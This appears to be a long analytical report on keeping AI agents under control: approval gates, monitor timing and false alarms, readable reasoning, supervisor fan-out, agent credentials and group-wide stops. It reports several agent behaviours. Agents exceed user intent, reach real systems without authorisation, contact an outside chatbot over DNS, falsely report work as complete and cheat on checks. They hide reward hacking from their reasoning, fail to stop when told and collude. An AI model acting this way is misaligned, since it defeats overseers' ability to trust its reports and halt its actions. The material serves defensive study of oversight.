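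The check has two stages. A quick yes-or-no decision, tuned to be cautious, clears most actions. If it flags one, the model reasons about the action at greater length and either allows or blocks it. The agent receives the reason for any block and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks a person to take over or, if nobody is available, ends the run.

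In Anthropic's first tests, this procedure blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

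The second model later did better, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. In a review of real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A second model is also not always the better reviewer. Yan's model-based review blocked about 54% of excessive actions, slightly fewer than people who had to approve each action. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

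Under TS 8200, the second model can count as a controller even though it belongs to the same product as the agent, because it can block the agent's actions from outside the agent's loop. The harness's handover to a person after repeated blocks is a transfer of control.

The second model is still a weaker controller than a fixed rule in the harness, because engineers cannot verify a language model the way they can verify a few lines of code. The two models may also miss the same problems if they come from the same company. And the second model has access to only part of the agent's state. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123", the second model cannot determine whether that name came from a search result or the agent invented it. For a high-risk system under the AI Act, a person would still have to oversee both models.

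### Holding only part of the plan

Approval is more practical if the agent can continue other work while it waits. Nannini and colleagues propose that the harness trace how the planned actions depend on each other, then suspend only those that need the result of the held action. Once someone decides, the harness rechecks the suspended actions against current information before running them.

Suppose the rental company's agent plans to sell an old van, send the buyer a receipt, cancel the van's insurance and book repairs for three other vans. The harness holds the sale until a manager approves it. The receipt has to wait because it needs the sale price, but the agent can book the repairs. If the manager approves the sale the next morning, the harness first checks that nobody has rented the van in the meantime.

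The insurance shows a weakness in the proposal. Cancelling it requires only the policy number, which the agent already has, so under a rule that suspends only actions with a data dependency, the agent could cancel the insurance on a van that the manager then decides to keep. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a rule that the sale comes first. Khan's tests, in which actions went ahead while a run was supposedly paused, also show that frameworks do not yet reliably separate held actions from permitted ones. Nannini and colleagues have not tested their proposal, so it is unclear how often an agent's plan would reveal all the dependencies that matter.

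### Testing the bounds

Tests of permissions should assume that the agent will do the worst its access allows. Testers could take over the rental company's agent, keep its real permissions and try to cause each outcome on a list of forbidden ones in a copy of the company's systems. They should be allowed to combine permitted actions and write their own scripts. If a forbidden outcome requires a credential that the agent never receives, no choice of commands will produce it.

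Human approval needs a separate test during normal work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a request. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect. The company could plant them in an employee's first week and again after three months, and give the same proposals to a second model. A fall in the employee's detection rate would be much better evidence of fatigue than a high approval rate.

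The company should then count harmful runs as well as harmful actions. If 300 typical runs of 1,000 actions each cause no harm, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs cause harm. This holds even if harmful actions cluster within a run, provided the runs are independent of each other.

If testers with full control of the agent could not cause any forbidden outcome, permissions would be enough for that set of tools and outcomes. If they succeeded only by combining permitted steps, the company would need gates that track the history of files and payments, as Hossain and colleagues' software does for files. If the remaining failures resembled the deleted branches, where the command was permitted and only the user's intention made it wrong, stricter permissions would also block legitimate work. The company would have to notice such mistakes early enough to repair them.

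## Whether monitoring can catch trouble in long runs

The agent that deleted the remote branches already had the access it needed, so limiting the damage depended on somebody noticing the mistake. A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and can raise an alert. Monitoring helps meet the first of the two conditions in TS 8200, that a controller can learn enough about the system's state, but not the second. After an alert, somebody has to press stop, withdraw a credential or restore a backup, and the alert is useful only if one of these steps can still prevent or repair the harm.

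### An alert has a deadline

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in which deciding and acting took far longer than noticing the problem. An agent used DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI killed the run 2.5 hours after the review began. An instant monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes.

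A monitor's detection rate therefore overstates its benefit. Let *d* be the share of harmful actions that the monitor detects, *t* the time from the action to an effective response, and *T* the time until the harm becomes permanent. If the monitor detects fast and slow harms equally well, the share that the company can still prevent or repair is

*d* · *P*(*T* > *t*).

Suppose the monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and the staff need 20 minutes to respond. If half of the harms become permanent before the staff can respond, the company can act in time on only 47.5% of them.

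Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separates asynchronous monitoring of the company's internal agents from blocking interventions, such as sandboxes and classifiers that can stop an action. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. This makes sense because a late alert may still help with a reversible threat, but an irreversible one has to be stopped before it happens.

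Developers sometimes discover incidents only months after they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. The fourth took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

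### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can read four kinds of evidence about an agent, each with its own gaps.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Which command the agent ran, when and with what arguments | What a script does once it runs, or why the agent ran it |
| Effects on outside systems | Whether a payment went out or a record still exists | Anything in a system that the company cannot query, and effects that appear later |
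| Written reasoning | What the agent is about to try, sometimes before it acts | Considerations that the model does not write down |
| The agent's own report | A quick overview of several hours' work | Whatever the agent got wrong or left out |

The agent's own report is the easiest evidence to read but also the weakest. Shapira and colleagues (2026), whom Nannini and colleagues cite, saw agents report tasks as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. The migration agent might report that it has moved all 40,000 customers when the new table contains only 38,500. A manager who reads only the report would close the job and perhaps delete the old backup to save space. A database query that counts the rows would reveal the gap without any language model.

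Checking effects can fail too, because an agent may satisfy the check without doing the work. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the report, 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If the migration agent's task is to make the row counts match, it could add 1,500 empty rows. To catch this, the company would also have to compare a sample of the records themselves.

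A monitor could see the agent adding those rows in its tool calls, but would recognize the problem only if it knew the rows should not be empty. The agent might also explain its plan in a sentence of its written reasoning, which is why developers value that reasoning and why its reliability matters.

### What the European logging draft requires

Every monitor that reads tool calls or effects depends on somebody having recorded them. In May 2026, CEN submitted prEN 18229-1, the draft European standard on logging, to its members for enquiry. These are national standards bodies such as DIN. The draft requires an AI system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. The records must serve four purposes:

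- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider follow the system after it goes on the market
- letting the deployer monitor its operation
- meeting the specific rules for remote biometric identification.

An "event" is a change of state or circumstances, and the definition explicitly includes an expected change that does not occur. This is useful for catching agents that report work they have not done. If the refund agent reports a payment that the provider never confirms, the missing confirmation is an event that the harness could log. However, the draft's examples come mostly from conventional systems, and none is a tool call. They include a temperature reading, a device switching off, and a change in processor use or prediction accuracy.

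According to the draft, traceability under Article 12 of the AI Act means that an authority or provider must be able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The logs must be detailed enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For an agent, this would presumably require recording the model version, the available tools and the contents of its memory.

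If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A fixed retention period may be too short. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it could not have found the January incident in August. But the draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and counts damage to property only if it can lead to one of these. Deleting a shop's sales figures might therefore not count as harm, though deleting a patient's allergy records could.

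These requirements would give investigators good material for reconstructing an event after it happens. The clause titles cover choosing, storing and protecting records, but none mentions alerts or how soon they must arrive. The clause on events that help a deployer monitor operation fits on one page. A provider could keep a complete log without anyone reading it until a customer complains.

### How long agents run

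The longer an agent runs, the more a monitor has to read. METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes about half the time. *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* puts the figure for early 2026 at more than two days. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks.

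An agent may finish two days of human work much faster, so its time horizon doesn't show how long it runs. There are fewer figures for how long agents run unattended. In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. That figure is almost a year old and covers one product. Much longer runs do occur, since OpenAI's run with the outside chatbot continued for at least two and a half hours after the monitor's alert.

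An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds makes 2,880 calls in an eight-hour night. A monitor that reads the log once an hour may be up to 360 calls behind. Continuous reading removes this delay, but the number of alerts is still a problem.

### One real alert in 106

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or about one in 106, are for harmful actions.

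In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*d* · *b* / (*d* · *b* + *f* · (1 − *b*)).

The table shows how much each number matters.

| Harmful actions | Detected | False alarms | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 1 in 106 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 1 in 12 |
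| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 1% | 1 in 1,054 |

Cutting false alarms by 90% improves the result about ninefold, while perfect detection hardly changes it. A company that chooses a monitor by its detection rate alone may therefore buy one that raises too many false alarms for its staff to use.

The harm rate is the hardest number to know, and it varies widely with the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. If a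 monitor judged whole runs in a test like this with the same 95% and 1% rates, about 96% of its alerts would be correct.

After finding the fourth incident in its own security tests, Anthropic widened its search for similar incidents to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. Because the first scan was not looking for harm, the other flagged transcripts were not false alarms in the usual sense. But a person would have needed over 150,000 hours to read all 9.2 million at one minute each.

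A practical remedy may be to have a second program check the first one's alerts. If the second program keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 585 of the original 10,094 alerts remain, and roughly one in seven is real. Overall detection falls from 95% to 85.5%. This calculation assumes that the two programs make errors independently, which is optimistic if both are versions of the same model.

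### What false alarms do to the reviewer

If only one alert in 106 is real, a reviewer can dismiss every alert unread and be right more than 99% of the time. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment needed 33 seconds with the best approval display. At that rate, a reviewer who read every alert properly would spend almost an hour for each real one.

Automation bias also makes trouble harder to catch. A reviewer may accept a monitor's harmless-sounding description without checking the action, or take the absence of alerts as evidence that nothing is wrong. Article 14 requires overseers to remain aware of this bias, but Langer and colleagues point out that it is hard to assess whether someone recognises it. An auditor can confirm that an employee was warned about it, but that is weak evidence of how the employee handles the hundredth alert of the day.

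Experiments on approval prompts give some idea of how the rarity of danger affects reviewers. In Anthropic's coding study, where danger was rare, only 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where unsafe requests were common, reviewers with the best display refused about 76% of them. The two studies used different people, tasks and displays, so the whole difference can't be attributed to rarity. But a reviewer of alerts works under conditions closer to those in Anthropic's study.

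If reviewers acted on real alerts at these two rates, they would act on only about 13% or 72% of harmful actions, even with a monitor that detected 95% of them. The 13% figure is probably too pessimistic, because an alert signals a possible problem and so may get more attention than a routine prompt. It still shows that how often reviewers act on alerts can matter more than how many harmful actions the monitor detects.

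Langer and colleagues mention that a standard could specify maximum durations for oversight work. They also suggest controlled experiments that compare ways of explaining a system's output to its overseers. For agents, such an experiment should keep real alerts as rare as they are in practice, since a reviewer who expects every second alert to be real will read more carefully.

### Whether written reasoning stays readable

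Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. On 2 December, AISI reported that its pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening.

Training can cause this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

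Over the run, features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, even though terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Judged by the reasoning alone, the model would have seemed to be improving. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have found at most 89% of them at the beginning and 64% at the end.

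In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the model's reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same throughout, so the penalty is a likely cause of the change in the affected run. That run was small and did not contribute to a production model, so its percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. The result still shows that a developer can accidentally weaken the evidence a monitor relies on, months before any customer uses the agent.

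Anthropic, like Google, has exposed reasoning to such pressure. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August document, lists this among the practices that Anthropic disclosed. A rental company that buys an agent cannot tell from the transcripts whether this happened. It would need the developer to disclose how it trained the model, which TS 8200's tests of a finished system would not reveal.

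### What outside reviewers found

Companies usually evaluate their own monitors, so outside reviews are particularly important. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

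Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers cannot check those examples. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The finding is good evidence against taking published detection rates at face value, but it does not give a more accurate rate.

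In an earlier review, published in March, METR (2026) found a similar problem with tests before release. It noted that Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. METR concluded that similar misbehaviour might remain undetected. Monitoring real work avoids part of this problem, provided that the monitor covers that work.

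Monitoring may not cover every agent or work all the time. The same commentary by thezvi lists an instance of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. That classifier guards against misuse by people, but a monitor of agents can fail in the same way. If it stops producing alerts, the agents may appear to be behaving well. The rental company could check that the monitor still works by planting a harmless test event every day and confirming that an alert follows.

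### What imperfect monitors can still do

Defenders of monitoring can accept most of these findings. Rein observes that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left much evidence in reasoning and logs. According to the summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. Real misbehaviour may be harder to catch, but a company without a monitor would catch almost none of it in time.

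Harm often takes several steps, which gives a monitor several chances to detect it. If a harmful plan has three visible steps and the monitor has an independent 80% chance of detecting each, it misses all three in only 0.8% of cases. But the detections are probably not independent. If the agent puts all three steps in one script, a monitor that cannot read scripts could miss them all almost every time.

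The better argument is that monitors can work with permission gates. Suppose the harness lets reversible actions proceed and queues alerts about them for the next morning. Before an irreversible action, it waits for the monitor's check, and if there is an alert, it holds the action until a person decides. In Anthropic's data on tool calls, about eight actions in 1,000 are irreversible. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the harness would wrongly hold one action in every twelve or thirteen runs of 1,000 actions. If it held every action that triggered an alert, false alarms would interrupt somebody about ten times per run.

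This arrangement also removes the deadline for reviewing the most urgent alerts, because a held payment can wait until Monday. It works only if the harness correctly identifies which actions are irreversible. If an employee deletes a backup to save space, the agent's next deletion becomes irreversible, but the harness may still class it as routine. The arrangement also would not help with an action that looks right in every record, such as a refund to a customer who lied about the brakes.

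### Testing a monitor in use

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside an AI company and test specific claims about its monitors. Three of the claims are that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. The proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking, so it tests whether someone would notice an incident but not whether they could prevent it.

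A test of controllability would have to include false reports of completion and harms spread over several hours. Testers could plant harmful actions at random points in long runs, aim each one at a copy of the real system, and measure the time until a control point takes effect. The reviewers should not know which days contain planted actions.

If the company responded in time to all 59 planted actions, the testers could be 95% confident that it would respond in time to at least 95% of such actions. To preserve the ratio of one real alert in 106, its reviewers would also have to read about 6,200 false alarms. At 33 seconds each, that would take nearly 60 hours, which the company could spread over a few months.

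The testers should then repeat the exercise with the agent's written reasoning hidden from the monitor. If the company still responded in time, tool calls and outside effects would be enough evidence, and losing readable reasoning would matter less for that agent. If the company did far worse, a controllability standard for agents would also have to cover how developers train their models, because no change to the harness could restore the missing reasoning.

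## Whether control holds over many agents at once

ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes a system and its controller. A company may instead run 200 copies of the same agent, each able to start sub-agents, with a few employees supervising them all. Even if each copy is controllable on its own, the employees may not have time to control them all, and an order that works on one copy may not reach the others.

### How many agents one person can supervise

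Robotics researchers have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once. It depends on two quantities. *Neglect time*, *NT*, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. *Interaction effort*, *IE*, is roughly the time a person then has to spend on it. One robot takes up *IE*/(*IE* + *NT*) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse:

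*FO* = (*IE* + *NT*) / *IE* = 1 + *NT*/*IE*.

Suppose each of the rental company's refund agents works alone for 12 minutes, then needs an employee's help for 3 minutes. Each agent takes up 3 of every 15 minutes of an employee's time, so one employee can supervise five agents, and 200 agents need 40 employees.

The true number of agents per employee is lower. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) describes the formula as an attempt to predict an upper bound for identical, independent vehicles. An employee could reach that bound only if the agents asked for help one after another. In practice, three may ask at once and then none for ten minutes. The table shows how this random timing affects one employee who answers requests in order. It assumes that working and interaction times are exponentially distributed, with means of 12 and 3 minutes.

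| Agents per employee | Agents working, on average | Average wait for help | Employees for 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 minutes | 100 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 minutes | 67 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.4 minutes | 50 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.7 minutes | 40 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 15.2 minutes | 20 |

If an employee's five agents never needed help at the same time, four of them would be working at any moment. If they need help at random times, an average of 3.2 are working, and an agent waits longer for help than the help itself takes. Going from five agents to ten adds less than one working agent on average. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same plateau in robot teams.

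The company could shorten the waits by letting any free employee answer the next request, but that employee would have to read up on an unfamiliar case. If the extra reading raised the interaction time from three minutes to four, fan-out would fall from five to four, and the company would need 50 employees.

Supervising more machines also makes each one harder to supervise, because the person has to remember what all of them are doing. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) adds that the formula ignores false alarms, which can take up much of a reviewer's time.

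*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimate fan-out. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. If the refund agent can work for 12 minutes but a nervous employee checks it after six, fan-out is three. An employee who trusts it for 24 minutes leaves it stuck, or making mistakes, for half of that time. The robot's ability therefore sets only an upper limit on fan-out.

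These studies concern robots, so they show what limits a supervisor but not how many refund or coding agents one person can manage. Neglect time also measures falling performance rather than danger. Olsen and Goodrich mention a robot that moves quickly towards its target and into a dead end. Similarly, an agent could work for 12 minutes without needing help and take nine seconds of that time to delete a database. The 40 employees might be enough to keep 200 agents busy, but the formula gives no reason to think they could keep the agents safe.

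### Which agent holds which key

If all 200 refund agents use the same payment key, the payment provider cannot tell them apart. An engineer who finds that agent 17 is paying the wrong people can revoke the key, but this also stops the other 199.

In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned against shared credentials. Its post *Back to the Future* explains that a shared, fixed key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. Short-lived agents should have credentials that expire as quickly as they do.

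*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, goes further. It proposes binding each agent's short-lived identity to facts that others can verify, such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking those facts at every critical operation. If somebody altered agent 17's code, the agent would fail its next check, and the company could revoke its identity and leave the others running.

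Sub-agents need a rule for inheriting authority. NIST points to draft specifications meant to ensure that permissions shrink as one agent delegates to another. If *A* is the set of actions an agent may take, the rule is

*A*(sub-agent) ⊆ *A*(parent).

A rule that no sub-agent may have more authority than its parent works for permissions such as reading a table, but not for amounts of money. A parent that may spend €500 could start ten sub-agents that may each spend €500. Every sub-agent would satisfy the rule, but together they could spend €5,000. The parent has to divide its budget *b* among its *k* sub-agents, so that *b*₁ + … + *b*ₖ ≤ *b*, and subtract whatever it hands over from what it may spend itself.

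Agents may also keep running after the user who authorised them has logged out. Bengio and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance whether the agent's credentials should then expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval. Passing them to someone else is a transfer of control in the sense of TS 8200, and if that person never takes over, the agent has no controller.

### Whether a stop reaches every agent

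Suppose the migration agent has started 50 sub-agents, and each has queued several batches for the database to process. If the sub-agents run as separate processes, stopping the parent agent does not stop them. Even after all 51 agents are stopped, the batches still in the queue remain for the database to process.

A group stop must also follow the right order. If an engineer lists the running agents and then stops them one by one, an agent near the bottom of the list may start another that isn't on it. The harness should first refuse to start new agents, then withdraw the credentials of the parent and all its descendants, and then cancel the queued work. To do this, it needs a record of which agent started which. Expiring credentials are a useful backstop. If they last five minutes, a sub-agent missing from the record loses access within that time.

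Small failure rates also add up across agents. If a stop signal works on each agent 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 200 agents keeps going. A company can avoid this by sending every agent's outside actions through one gateway. Closing the gateway then succeeds or fails once for the whole group.

Limiting the number of agents makes each of these steps easier. If each agent can start five others, down to three levels below the first agent, one request can lead to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. With only one level, the maximum is six. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic's Managed Agents framework limits both the depth of delegation and the number of agents that can run at once in a session.

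### When two controllers disagree

When several employees supervise the same agents, one may tell an agent to continue while another tells it to stop. A simple rule is to let the harness carry out only the actions in *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂, where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets of actions that the two employees permit. An instruction to stop then always overrides an instruction to continue. The drawback is that any one employee can halt the work, as can an attacker who takes over the least protected account.

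The rule fails when both orders call for action. One employee may tell the migration agent to finish filling the new table while another tells it to restore the old one. Both actions are permitted, but doing both would leave the records in a worse state than doing either one. In this case, only one person at a time should hold the control points for the database. TS 8200 has terms for this, since it describes a controller as engaging and disengaging control, but the designer would have to add the rule that the second employee cannot engage control until the first has disengaged.

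Conflicts between a person and a program may be harder to notice. Suppose a manager pauses sub-agent 17. Its parent agent receives no answer, treats the sub-agent as broken and starts a replacement, so the task continues even though sub-agent 17 has paused.

The parent agent acts as a controller because it is outside the sub-agent and gives it instructions. The company therefore has to rank its controllers, with people above parent agents, and attach the manager's pause to the task so that the pause also applies to any replacement agent.

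### When identical copies fail together

The 200 refund agents share a model, a harness and perhaps a memory. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average two will fail each day, whether or not their failures are related. If the failures are independent, ten or more agents should fail on the same day less than once in 10,000 days. If the failures all have the same cause, no agent fails on 99 days out of 100, and all 200 fail on the other day.

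Most cases probably lie between these extremes. If *N* is the number of agents, *p* the probability that each fails and ρ the correlation between any two agents' failures, the variance of the number of failures is

*N* · *p* · (1 − *p*) · [1 + (*N* − 1) · ρ].

For the refund agents, the standard deviation is 1.4 failures if ρ = 0 and 6.4 if ρ = 0.1. A weak correlation matters in a large group because it applies to every pair of agents, and 200 agents form 19,900 pairs.

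Experiments on single agents suggest that some failures are much more uniform than others. The GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agents in Munirathinam's tests never stopped when told to, so a company relying on either model to stop itself would probably have lost control of every copy. By contrast, only some of the agents that lost the user's instruction during compaction deleted emails.

The staffing plan also fails when many agents run into the same problem at once. If the payment provider changes its error messages and all 200 agents ask for help at the same time, 40 employees need 15 minutes to handle the requests. Running some of the agents on a different model would not help here, because the cause lies outside the model.

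Groups of agents can fail in other ways even when each agent works as intended. Bengio and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which identifies three failure modes, including miscoordination and conflict. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two migration agents pick the same batch and create duplicate customer records. *Conflict* occurs when agents have different goals. For example, an agent responsible for customer satisfaction might repeatedly offer discounts that an agent responsible for revenue cancels.

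*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation between agents. The rental company's pricing agent and a competitor's might both learn that neither gains from undercutting the other, and customers would pay more. Checking each agent against its own limits would not reveal this, because every price could be within the permitted range. The rental company also could not stop the competitor's agent.

Bengio and colleagues report that Microsoft's tests of larger numbers of interacting agents revealed risks that appear only at the level of the network. These include malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent like a computer worm, false information that grows more prominent as agents repeat it, and attacks that pass through a chain of agents without any agent detecting them. Bengio and colleagues give no failure rates, so their account is evidence that such failures can occur, but not that they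 are common.

### What standards bodies are doing

NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Koch and Wellbrock, the initiative covers identity, authorisation and the protocols that agents use to communicate. On 5 February, NIST (2026) published a concept paper for a related project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, and accepted comments on it until 2 April.

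In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how organisations should issue and revoke keys. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the NIST project would trace each action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority. It would mostly adapt existing identity standards. The August post on shared credentials drew on the public comments, and Booth (2026) followed it in October with a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

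The project is meant to lead to a practical guide based on commercially available technology. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, agents from untrusted outside sources are out of scope for now. That excludes the competitor's pricing agent and any customer's agent that writes to the refund agent. The US government has the same problem internally. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to the official Doug Cossa, the government has no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies.

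China is working on a central register of AI agents. Bengio and colleagues describe a 2026 guide from the country's internet regulator that calls for a platform where anyone could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates. A Chinese standards committee is also drafting separate identifiers for an agent's software package and for each running instance. The distinction matters because an engineer may need to stop one faulty copy or every copy of a faulty version.

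Identity helps with credentials and with tracing sub-agents, but an agent with a valid identity can still pay the wrong customer. The closest official guidance on controlling groups of agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, in October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the document's term for AI in general.) Its definition of an agent system can include several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them. Under this guidance, developers should restrict communication between agents to intended channels, watch for ways agents could copy model weights, build mechanisms to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, and run drills.

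These ten practices are voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They support the view that control belongs outside the model, but do not set a maximum number of agents per supervisor or a rule for which of two controllers should prevail.

More basically, ISO/IEC could settle what counts as one agent. The current definition in ISO/IEC 22989 fits both a single sub-agent and a parent together with its 50 sub-agents. A company could therefore test the stop function of one copy and describe all 200 as controllable. A revised definition could close this gap by specifying whether an agent includes the sub-agents it starts. This would not directly change anyone's duties in the EU because, as Nannini and colleagues note, neither the AI Act nor the draft harmonised standards use "agent" as a legal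 category.

### The group as the unit of control

Another remedy is to treat all agents that share a purpose as one system, with its own states, control points and limits. Bengio and colleagues recommend system-wide controls designed for failures that compound or occur together. One measure they report is a preset cap on the damage a single fault can do across connected agents.

The refund agents show why limits on individual agents are not enough. Each agent can pay up to €100 per refund without approval. Suppose a fault makes each of the 200 agents issue one €80 refund a minute, and staff need 20 minutes to respond. The company loses 200 × 20 × €80 = €320,000, although no payment exceeded the limit. If the whole group may make only ten refunds a minute, the loss is €16,000. A shared spending limit of €5,000 in any hour caps the loss at €5,000.

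| Shared limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds per minute | A fault that spreads faster than people can respond | Delays when a storm makes hundreds of customers cancel |
| Total spending per hour | Many small payments that add up to a large loss | One faulty agent can use up the money for all the others |
| Number of agents running | Sub-agents that start more sub-agents | Work has to wait even when nothing is wrong |

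These limits need a shared record that every harness consults. Koch and Wellbrock describe research in which runtime rules are functions of the agent's identity, its earlier steps, its next action and the state of the organisation. The group's total spending would be part of the organisation's state. The program that keeps the total must check the available money and reserve it in one atomic operation. Otherwise, if the group has spent €4,900 of a €5,000 limit, two agents could each find €100 available, each pay out €80 at the same moment and take the total to €5,060.

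The shared record is also a new point of failure. If it becomes unavailable, the company has to choose between stopping all 200 agents and letting them run without shared limits. For refunds, stopping is probably better, since customers can wait an hour. Agents that answer emergency calls could not simply stop. To keep one agent from using up the whole budget, the company can give each agent a smaller limit within the shared one.

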